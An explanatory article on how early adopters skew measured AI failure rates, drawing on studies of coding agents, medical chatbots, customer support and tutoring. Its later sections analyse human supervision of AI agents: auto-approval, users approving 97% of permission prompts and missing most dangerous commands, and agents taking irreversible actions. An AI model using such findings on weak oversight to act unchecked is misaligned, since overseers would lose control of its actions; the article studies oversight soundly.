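# Early-adopter selection effects in observed AI deployment failures

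## What a failure rate from early use measures

Early-adopter selection effects are differences between the failure rate measured among an AI system's first users and the rate among later users that result from who the first users were and what they did with the system. The first people to try a new coding assistant tend to be programmers, who run the code, see it break and fix it. If an accountant who cannot program later has the same assistant write a script for tax returns, the failure rate measured among programmers may be too low, too high or about right for this new use. Determining which is true requires evidence about the particular system.

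### Failures, uses and harm

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses. A failure might be a false statement or a response that breaks the developer's policy. A use might be a message, a whole conversation, a task, a person active in a given week, or a decision based on an answer. Harm is the damage that follows when a failure takes effect in the world. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug and a pharmacist corrects it, the chatbot has failed but caused no harm. An uncaught failure is one that nobody corrects before it takes effect.

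A rate can differ several times over depending on whether it is calculated per user or per message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.01% of messages. For signs of unusual emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. A single qualifying message is enough to include a person in the weekly count, so the share of users is five or seven times the share of messages. These figures include conversations the model handled well, so they are not failure rates, but the choice of denominator affects failure rates in the same way. Comparing a per-message rate from early users with a per-person rate from later ones would show a steep rise even if nothing had changed. OpenAI also cautions that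 because these events are so rare, small differences in method can change the reported numbers considerably.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking of models by factual error rate. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from around GPT-5's release in 2025, gives two measures for the same traffic. With o3, 12.7% of claims were wrong and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major wrong claim. With GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%, so it did slightly worse than o3 per claim but better per response. The newer gpt-5-thinking had rates of 4.5% and 4.8%, about 65% lower than o3's per claim and 78% lower per response.

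Part of the gap arises because the second measure leaves out minor errors. An o3 response made nearly nine claims on average, so if errors had occurred independently in each claim, around 70% of responses would have contained at least one. The reported 22% is far lower because it excludes minor errors and, probably, because errors cluster in bad responses. The error rate per claim is more useful to someone looking up a single fact, and the rate per response to someone who acts on the whole answer.

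A failure rate depends as much on which uses are sampled as on how failures are counted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) again reports factual errors both by claim and by response, but on prompts the company chose for their difficulty, and it warns that the rates do not reflect how common errors are in normal use. In the same document, the new GPT-5.6 Sol model did significantly worse on self-harm than its predecessor in simulated conversations with adversarial users, yet online testing found no increase in bad responses. The company said it would look into the disparity. Such gaps are a large part of why developers want data from real use, and early adopters are the first to supply it.

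### Who comes first

The standard account of who adopts an innovation, and when, comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers. His *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003) sorts the members of a social system by how early they adopt, into innovators, early adopters, early majority, late majority and laggards. The total number of adopters follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. The usual shares for the five groups, which the consumer study *US and UK Consumer Adoption of Cultivated Meat* repeats, are 2.5%, 13.5%, 34%, 34% and 16%. These shares come from dividing up a bell curve of adoption dates, and nobody should read much into the exact numbers. Outside this scheme, "early adopters" refers more loosely to the people or organisations that use a system in its first period of availability, including Rogers's innovators. This wider sense is the useful one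 for failure rates.

How the people in these groups differ matters more than each group's share. Much of the early evidence came from farms. *Adopters of New Farm Ideas*, a bulletin by Bohlen, Coughenour and colleagues, including Rogers, summarizes research on how farmers took up hybrid corn, weed sprays and bulk milk tanks. The first to adopt had the most schooling (in one Midwestern study, they averaged a little more than high school, compared with a little more than grade school for the laggards). They also had larger farms and higher incomes, were more willing to borrow and take risks, and were more likely to know agricultural scientists personally. Rogers adds that innovators cope better with uncertainty, which they need to do because nobody around them has tried the innovation yet.

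The same bulletin contains an early version of the problem with failure rates. Farmers deciding whether a practice would suit them relied most on friends and neighbours, and most sought advice from farmers of somewhat higher standing than themselves. A late adopter would often have judged a weed spray by how well it worked on a bigger and more efficient farm.

Thinner evidence suggests a similar pattern for AI. *The technology acceptance model and adopter type analysis* describes four clusters of people in a sample of roughly a thousand. The cluster that the researchers called early adopters, 22% of the sample, was young and highly educated, reported the most computer experience and used AI several days a week. But an algorithm formed the clusters and the researchers matched them to Rogers's categories afterwards, so the label is based on their resemblance to Rogers's early adopters rather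 than on when they began using AI.

None of this establishes how a system's failure rate varies with who uses it. Skilled people may catch more errors, but they may also attempt harder tasks. Later users also often get a different product. According to the cultivated-meat study, the two majority groups may wait for versions in which the makers have fixed the initial problems.

### The case for releasing in stages

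Developers of large AI models commonly release a system to a limited group, observe how it is used and then widen access. When OpenAI opened its API (an interface that lets other people build software on its models) in June 2020, the first users were developers and researchers. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reports that deployment taught the company far more about misuse than research alone could have, including that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. In Europe, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which is guidance for developers of general-purpose AI models who sign up to it, lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. A developer might admit only vetted users at first and expand access based on monitoring after release.

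OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single sudden leap. If so, the only sensible course was to treat current systems with more caution than their capabilities seemed to require, which is why OpenAI says it withheld GPT-2 at first. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If progress is continuous in this way, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment helps safety. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment.

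OpenAI's newer *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that developers should begin with limited, monitored deployment because test conditions never perfectly match real use. It says they should be able to pause or roll back the deployment, and should use what they learn to improve tests and safeguards before giving more people access.

Much of what early use reveals is valid whoever the first users are. A flaw that appears when ten thousand programmers use a system is real, and fixing it will usually help everyone who uses the system later. A single observed failure proves that the failure is possible. It is less reliable to infer from a low early failure rate that later failures will also be rare. A developer who widens access because the early rate is low has to assume that the next group's rate will be about the same, or will differ by an amount the developer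 can estimate.

Most published argument about iterative deployment concerns a different step, from today's model to tomorrow's. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thinks the company still relies too heavily on the absence of abrupt changes. He argues that a precaution that has worked so far can stop working when capabilities jump, and that people who wait for visible harm before responding to exponential growth will be too late. He supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but in the longer run only if developers also use it to learn when to stop.

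Even if the model never changes, its users do when a release expands from vetted testers to the general public. Inferring the public's failure rate from the testers' therefore needs its own support, however smooth AI progress turns out to be. OpenAI states that, to be most useful, an evaluation should reflect the distribution of what happens in real deployment. The first stage of a release is in effect an evaluation of the second, so this principle ought to apply there too. In September 2026, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning was about alignment tests, but the same caution should apply to a first month without observed failures among selected users.

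Under the European *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, developers describe how a model has been used and how they expect people to use it, and they name the foreseeable conditions under which their case for its safety would no longer hold. A change in the mix of users would fit naturally among those conditions, although the Code does not mention it explicitly.

### Shares and rates

The effect of a changing mix is simple to write down. Divide all uses into groups, say by the user's expertise, the kind of task and the setting. Let s be a group's share of all uses and r its own failure rate. The overall failure rate F is the sum over the groups of share times rate:

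F = Σ s × r

Put a prime on the same quantities for later use. The change in the overall rate then splits exactly into two sums:

F′ − F = Σ (s′ − s) × r + Σ s′ × (r′ − r)

The first sum is the composition effect, the part of the change that comes from a different mix of users, tasks and settings, with each group's rate held fixed. The second is the change within groups, which includes anything that changes the rate for a given kind of user on a given kind of task, such as a better model, a new interface or more practice.

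The numbers in this table are invented.

| Group | Early share of uses | Early failure rate | Later share of uses | Later failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2% | 30% | 1% |
| Novices | 20% | 10% | 70% | 5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 3.6% | 100% | 3.8% |

Each group's failure rate has halved, but the overall rate has risen slightly. The composition effect added 4.0 percentage points, and the improvement within groups subtracted 3.8. A developer who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that a year of reliability work had achieved nothing. If the model had not changed, the overall rate would have risen from 3.6% to 7.6%.

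The split between the composition effect and the change within groups depends on choices that an analyst has to state. The composition effect here uses the early failure rates, which are the ones a developer has when deciding whether to widen access. With the later rates, the composition effect is 2.0 points and the change within groups is minus 1.8. The split also depends on how uses are grouped. If an analyst groups them by expertise alone while the tasks are also getting harder, the harder tasks will look like worse performance within each group. The shares are shares of uses, so one person who sends a thousand messages counts as much as a thousand people who send one each.

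A single number for improvement can mislead even when the users stay the same, as OpenAI's August 2026 figures show. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two new models, made over 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on hard medical, legal and financial prompts, but roughly 30% fewer on the two other prompt sets. Its overall improvement therefore depends on who uses it and what they ask.

A developer who knows each group's early rate and can guess the later shares can predict the composition effect by reweighting the early data. The change within groups cannot be predicted from shares. If a group never appeared in early use, the early data provide no r for it.

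### From errors to harm

A failure rate treats a misspelt name and a fatal dose alike. To get from errors to harm takes two more factors:

Expected harm per use = chance of an error × chance that it goes uncaught × severity

The second factor is the chance that nobody catches an error once it has occurred, and severity is the average damage from the errors that get through. With these definitions, the product is exact even if the factors are not independent. It also fits how developers and regulators already think. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* estimate the probability and severity of harm, and the first two factors together give the probability. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers that would all have to fail before an incident occurs. The user's own checking is another layer, but the developer did not build it, and it is lost when the users who check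 leave.

In another invented example, the system makes an error in 5% of uses among early users, and someone catches 90% of the errors, which leaves uncaught failures in 0.5% of uses. Among later users, the system makes an error in 10% of uses and someone catches 40% of the errors, which leaves uncaught failures in 6%. The error rate has doubled and the share of errors that go uncaught has risen sixfold, from 10% to 60%, so uncaught failures are twelve times as common. If each uncaught failure also does three times the damage, expected harm per use is 36 times as high.

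A small drop in the catch rate can cause a large rise in uncaught failures. When the catch rate falls from 99% to 95%, the share of errors that go uncaught rises from 1% to 5%. Because the error rate also doubles in this example, uncaught failures increase tenfold, but a team that measured only the error rate would have reported a doubling.

Expertise, stakes and supervision each mainly affect one factor, though expertise can affect two, because a person who knows the subject may both ask better questions and notice wrong answers. When the factors all shift in the same direction, their proportional changes multiply. Averaging each factor separately over a mixed population then understates expected harm, because the high values occur in the same uses. Suppose half of all uses resemble the early ones above, with severity 1, and half resemble the later ones, with severity 3. Expected harm per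 use is 0.0925. Multiplying the average error rate (7.5%), the average uncaught share (35%) and the average severity (2) gives 0.0525, which is too low by more than two fifths.

Catching more errors can also offset a higher error rate and greater harm per error. A hospital might use the same system for work where each uncaught error does five times the damage and the error rate is 10%, double the early figure. If its staff catch 99% of the errors, uncaught failures fall to 0.1% of uses, and expected harm per use is the same as it was among the early adopters.

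## How failure rates vary with user expertise

Experts and novices can get quite different failure rates from the same AI system. Expertise can mean knowing the subject of the task, knowing how to program, or knowing the system well from months of use, and the gaps in current data depend heavily on which of these one means.

### Knowing the task

Some of the most detailed figures come from coding. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, covers about 400,000 sessions that some 235,000 people held with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code is a coding agent built on Anthropic's model, Claude. The user describes what they want, and the agent reads files, writes code and runs commands until it needs another instruction.

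A model read each transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely the user framed directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or be corrected by it. The rating applies only to the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spot the month-end case it gets wrong.

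A classifier also judged from the transcripts whether the user had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed at what they set out to do. The analysis excluded the roughly 8% of sessions that had no clear goal. The strictest measure, "verified success", counted only sessions that were judged successful and had at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the work, or explicit confirmation from the user.

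Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions at the intermediate level and above. They reached at least partial success 77% of the time, compared with 91–92% at the higher levels. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, and further expertise adds only a little. These figures are adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject, and whether the user has a software job.

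If a use is a session, the same data give several failure rates, depending on what counts as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Novices | More expert users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verified success | 85% | 67–72% | about 1.2 |
| Not even partial success | 23% | 8–9% | about 2.7 |
| Not even partial success, in sessions that hit trouble | 40% | 19–20% | about 2 |
| Abandoned, in sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% | about 3 |

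Many sessions without a hard sign of success probably ended well enough, so the first row overstates failure for everybody. The second row is closer to what most people would call a failure rate, and by that measure novices fail nearly three times as often. A session "hit trouble" if the transcript contained clear evidence of a problem, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Anthropic counted such a session as abandoned if it failed and Claude had written no code. Novices also recovered less often, with 4% of their troubled sessions ending in verified success, compared with 15% for experts.

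The method probably exaggerates the gap in some ways. The expertise rating and the outcome come from the same transcript, and one cue for expertise was who corrected whom, so a user who could not fix Claude's mistake may have been rated a novice for that reason. People who ask for tests and save their code in the usual way also leave more firm evidence of success, so some of the difference in verified success may reflect checking habits. On the other hand, a novice who confirms that a script works, without noticing that its results are wrong, has supplied evidence of success. Anthropic could not see what happened to the code after the session ended.

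Knowing how to program mattered much less. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, and people in other occupations in about 26%. In sessions that produced code, the figures were 34% and 29%, and for at least partial success they were 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than the software group, though Anthropic suggests they may just be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

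If programmers adopt the agent first and accountants follow, the accountants may fail only slightly more often, provided they use it for accounting. Developers have more reason to worry about later users working outside what they know, whatever their job title, because the 15% figure applies to them. However, accountants and lawyers who were already using a coding agent in early 2026 were early adopters within their own professions. The small gap between them and the programmers may not hold for colleagues who start two years later because their firm has told them to.

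### Time with the system

Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (2026), published in March, looks at tenure, that is, how long a person has been using the system. It takes conversations from one week in February 2026 and compares people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude itself assessed whether each conversation had succeeded. The analysis is a regression of the form

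success = a + b × (signed up at least six months ago) + controls

where success is 1 or 0 and b is the gap in the success rate between longer-standing and newer users.

Without controls, the gap is about 5 percentage points. It shrinks to about 3 when the regression compares only people doing the same narrowly defined task. So about two of the five points arise because longer-standing users bring tasks that are more likely to go well. The tasks with the longest average user tenure included AI research and revising manuscripts, while those with the shortest included writing haikus and checking sports scores. Adding controls for the model, type of use and country raises the gap to about 4 points.

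Practice could produce this gap, as people may learn what Claude does well, how much background to give it and when to push back. Anthropic finds that longer-standing users do work more iteratively and delegate less in a single instruction. Self-selection could explain the gap equally well. Those who signed up early may have been more technical from the start, or had work that suited the system, and people with poor results may have quit and left the data. The controls cannot distinguish between these explanations because they mostly cover the conversation rather than the user's background. Two people in the same country can bring the same company valuation to the same model, even if one of them has worked in finance for twenty years. A single week of data also cannot separate the effect of tenure from that of sign-up date, because users with longer tenure always signed up earlier.

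The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a wider release. If practice produces the gap, newcomers will close it within months, and a high failure rate after the release will be temporary. If the gap comes from who signed up first, newcomers will still be behind a year later. The 4-point gap is small compared with the 14- or 15-point gap in partial success between novices and intermediates in Claude Code, although the two studies measure success differently.

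### Members of the public with medical questions

The people in both Anthropic studies had chosen to use Claude. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults, aiming for a sample like the national population, and randomly assigned which system each person would use.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and four others listed the relevant conditions. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used chatbots running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. A control group used what they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.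 Each group gave 600 answers.

Given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as these users at choosing a course of action and clearly better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one.

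In conversations with users, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. The average was about 69%, roughly 26 points lower than when the same models were given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely and found that in 16 the user's first message left out information the model needed. The user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models' responses also contributed to the drop. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got the advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

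An even larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. Fewer than 34.5% of final answers contained one, so users must have left it out in about half or more of the conversations that had mentioned one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

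The experiment did not include a group of experts. It compared the model alone with laypeople using a model, and doctors using the same chatbot might also do worse than the model alone. Bean and colleagues cite earlier work in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model by itself. The drop from 95% to 34% therefore shouldn't be attributed entirely to the users' lack of medical knowledge.

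The researchers also tested two substitutes for human participants. On multiple-choice questions from medical exams, models sometimes scored above 80% on topics where people using them scored below 20%. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. Across scenarios, the simulated patients' results were unrelated to the human results for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing an action. A developer with few laypeople in its early data could not have used either method to fill that gap.

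### Newer models and lay users

All three models date from 2024, and the researchers collected their data between August and October of that year. Today's models are much stronger. But the 2024 models alone already scored 95% on naming conditions, so gaps in their medical knowledge did not hold participants back on that task. For laypeople to do better, a newer model would have to get them to report the symptoms they left out and make the right answer stand out.

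Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at asking for information that users leave out. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models that had to request clinical information one item at a time before giving a diagnosis and a treatment. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026, scored 68.1% overall and the worst scored 40.2%, and more recent models tended to do better. If that trend continues, incomplete descriptions should lower performance less, even if users don't learn to give better ones. However, the test had no human patients, and a worried person may answer a good question vaguely or wrongly.

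People can also skew a model's advice by how they describe a problem. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can recommend less urgent care when a description of symptoms includes reassurance from family or friends. A patient may well begin with such a remark, which a clinician would know to leave out.

Users' ability to judge answers may improve more slowly. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated the answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave to patients' questions. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three chatbots, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably and almost equally. For ChatGPT, laypeople tended to find the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete harder to understand. The study had only fifteen raters, and the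 laypeople were about 25 years old on average, so this is weak evidence at most. It is consistent with what happened when participants in the UK experiment had to choose among a chatbot's suggestions.

How the public acts on advice from current models is poorly documented. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a literature review, found that the evidence on checking one's own symptoms with a chatbot rested largely on what people said they would do. The 2024 figures therefore show that a capable model can be of little use to laypeople, but they are a poor estimate of how often laypeople fail with a model released this year.

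### Where novices gain most

Customer support shows the opposite pattern. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer support workers at a large software company as it introduced an AI assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. The most skilled fifth did not resolve more issues per hour, and they resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and had slightly less satisfied customers.

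Issues resolved per hour measures output, and most of the average gain was in speed. The closest measure of failure here is the share of chats that an agent did not resolve, which was about 18% before the tool and fell by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points. Novices can also gain the most from the tool and still fail the most, since a weak agent who improves by a third may remain behind a strong one who does not improve. In this company, though, new agents who had the assistant from the start resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

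The same data show an early-adopter selection effect within a single company. Managers decided who received the tool and when. Agents who later received it were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never received it during the study. With the tool, the first group resolved 2.5. A simple comparison of users with non-users would therefore have attributed 0.8 extra issues an hour to the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same agents over time, adjusted for their experience, and estimated the effect at 0.3.

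There is also evidence of learning by doing among customer service agents who received suggestions from AI software. When the software broke down, they still did better than they had before its introduction, and the longer they had used it, the more they had improved. However, they had learned how to deal with customers, which is different from learning how to get good results from an AI system.

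Stronger students benefited more from an AI tutor in a trial in Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. The researchers randomly assigned half of the classrooms to use a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini model in some lessons for eight weeks. Those classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others on a mathematics test. The benefit was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation by which a student started ahead. If that relationship is linear, the benefit was about 0.06 for a student one standard deviation below average and about 0.45 for a student one above. The researchers suspect that weaker students struggled with motivation, reading and using the devices. The trial measured learning rather than failure rates, but it shows that the same system can help some users far more than others.

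*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that questions aimed at building a skill rose from 68% of students' requests in the first week of the trial to 90% in the last, while requests for solutions fell from 25% to 10%. Self-selection probably doesn't explain the change, because teachers had whole classes use the tutor. Practice is a more plausible explanation, but the teachers were also gaining experience, and a newer version of Gemini was introduced for the final three weeks.

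### Framing the problem and judging the answer

How much expertise helps seems to depend on how much work the user has to do before and after the system answers. Someone has to decide what to ask for and which facts are relevant, and then judge whether the answer is right.

| Setting | Who frames the problem | Who judges the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The user | The user, with help from tests | People who know the task fail less |
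| Medical chatbots | The user | The user | Laypeople lose most of what the model knows |
| Customer support | The customer and the tool | The agent, then the customer | The least skilled gain most |
| Maths tutoring | The teacher and the student | Mostly the student | The strongest students gain most |

The support agents didn't have to write prompts because the assistant took the problem from the customer's messages. Its developers had trained it on conversations that included those of the company's best agents, and it made no suggestion when it had too little training data for the situation. Agents only had to decide whether a finished sentence looked right, and if the advice failed, the customer was still there to tell them. Novices could benefit because the tool supplied skills they lacked and required few others.

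In Claude Code, the division of labour helps explain why knowing the task matters and knowing how to program matters so little. Anthropic estimates that users make about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out. The agent now does most of what programmers are trained to do, but still depends on the user to know which reconciliation rules apply. Code is also unusual because even users who judge it poorly can often run it and see it fail, whereas someone at home can't test a list of possible diagnoses that way.

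The tutoring trial fits less well. Teachers prepared the opening prompts, so the students did not have to frame everything themselves. But Gemini left the reasoning to the students by design, asking a guiding question in 76% of its messages and giving a direct solution in only about 2%. A tutor that solved problems for students would probably have narrowed the gap in finished homework, and perhaps taught them less.

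This account is an inference from a few studies that differ in their models, tasks and measures of success. The medical experiment is the closest to a direct test, because it compares the same models with and without a person framing the question and judging the answer. A cleaner test would compare novices and experts using the same model in two forms, an open chat window and a tool that collects the facts itself, to see whether the gap between the groups closes with the tool.

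If the account is right, a developer who knows only that users are novices cannot predict how much more often they will fail. A patient typing symptoms into a chat window has to do both jobs unaided, but might do nearly as well as a nurse if the product asked a fixed set of questions and returned one clear instruction. Better models could have a similar effect, and Anthropic says that if expertise began to help less, this would suggest that models were starting to supply the judgment users now bring. Its seven months of data showed no such change, at least for programming background. Success rates rose for both software workers and everyone else, and the gap between them in sessions that produced code stayed at about five points.

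## How stakes and supervision change as use spreads

The use of AI agents fits fairly well with the common assumption that an AI system's early uses are low-stakes and that the stakes rise as it spreads. It fits less well with the related assumption that early use is closely supervised and that supervision later loosens. Chatbots fit this pattern badly, and in US hospitals the fastest-growing uses of predictive software are less risky than the most common one.

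### What early agents do

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending a message or changing a database. Each use of a tool is called a tool call. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a human must approve certain actions. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Actions that appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, made up only 0.8% of the total.

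These figures are Claude's judgments, based on each call, the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant there would be no consequences if the action went wrong, and a 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent was carrying out explicit human instructions, and a high score meant it was operating independently. Anthropic set no rigid criteria for each level so that Claude could weigh considerations that hadn't been listed in advance. Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions rather than as precise measurements.

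Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. The low risk score for trading seems odd, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. It also believes many of the riskiest groups came from security tests.

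The 73% estimate of human involvement is probably too high. In a sample Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. An agent that moderates users' posts, for example, handles text written by people who are not supervising it. The estimate may also miss some supervision, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

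Sampling by tool call also gives the most weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose an agent does one coding task, which takes 100 calls, and nine customer refunds, which take four calls each and end with an irreversible payment. Coding is then 10% of the tasks but 74% of the calls, while the payments are 7% of the calls but occur in 90% of the tasks. The share of tasks with an irreversible action could likewise be much higher than the 0.8% of calls that Anthropic found. If the average task took 50 calls and no task had more than one irreversible action, 40% of tasks would have one. Anthropic cannot count by task because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions.

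Finance looks much bigger in counts of organisations' deployments. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, cites a survey of people who build agents. Of the 69 who answered a question about fields of use, 48% named technology, 44% finance and banking, and 17% legal compliance. In the same survey, 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed them at most ten steps before a human stepped in. So agents had reached high-stakes industries early, but mostly under tight limits.

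Stein's own data cover 177,436 publicly available tools that developers released for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and about 90% of downloads. Over those 16 months, tools that change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or making a payment, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, while the share for tools that only read or analyse information fell. Most of the shift came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

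Stein estimated stakes by matching each tool to an occupation and using a US government survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. Most tools for taking action belonged to medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance was the exception, with far more of these tools than expected for its stakes. The number of tool packages that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

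This method rates the occupation rather than the task. Medical tools, for instance, tended to process images rather than authorise prescriptions. Downloads also reflect what developers are trying out, which may differ from what companies rely on every day. Even so, the payment figures suggest that stakes can rise steeply while most users are still programmers, so a developer who waits until accountants and nurses are users before considering stakes may be too late.

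### Supervision changes with experience

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve each action before it took it, at least until August 2026. Users could also let it run without asking. Anthropic's February study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions behind them stopped Claude partway through 5% of its turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

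One reading is that people check less as they come to trust the agent. Someone who gives blanket approval in advance can stop a bad command before it runs only if they happen to be watching. On this reading, the share of errors that nobody catches grows the longer someone uses the agent, even though the model and the user are the same.

Anthropic prefers a second reading, that users get better at choosing when to check. A newcomer who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's figures for its own staff give this some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic also released better models in those months, so the result doesn't show that the lighter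 supervision was harmless.

The interruptions are weak evidence of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Determining whether vigilance or task difficulty explains the interruptions would require knowing how many errors got through, which the study did not measure.

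Self-selection may explain part of the rise in auto-approval, as it may for the higher success rates of longer-standing users. Someone who reaches 750 sessions within a few months of signing up is an unusually heavy user, and may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust, which is plausible, but following the same accounts from their first session would test this better.

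If tenure does loosen supervision, a wave of new users will at first tighten it overall. For example, if newcomers auto-approve 20% of sessions and experienced users 40%, and each group accounts for half the sessions, the overall rate is 30%. If newcomers' share rises to three quarters, the rate falls to 25%, then climbs again as they gain experience. Something like this may have happened in early 2026. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code had nearly doubled to over 45 minutes by early January, then shortened somewhat while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that one cause was the larger and more varied user base, and another was people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

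Humans also appear to supervise complex tasks less often. In the API sample, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One possible reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Another is that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Claude Code partly made up for the lower supervision by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

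### What an approval is worth

When users stop approving each action, the protection they lose depends on how carefully they were reviewing those actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they seem to read plans but click through prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off entirely.

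Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an artificial environment. They knew that the researchers were evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

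Because manual approval catches so few dangerous commands, giving it up raises the share that go through only from 86% to 100%, or by about a sixth. A new user who reviews every action may therefore be only slightly safer than an experienced user who reviews none, at least against this kind of error.

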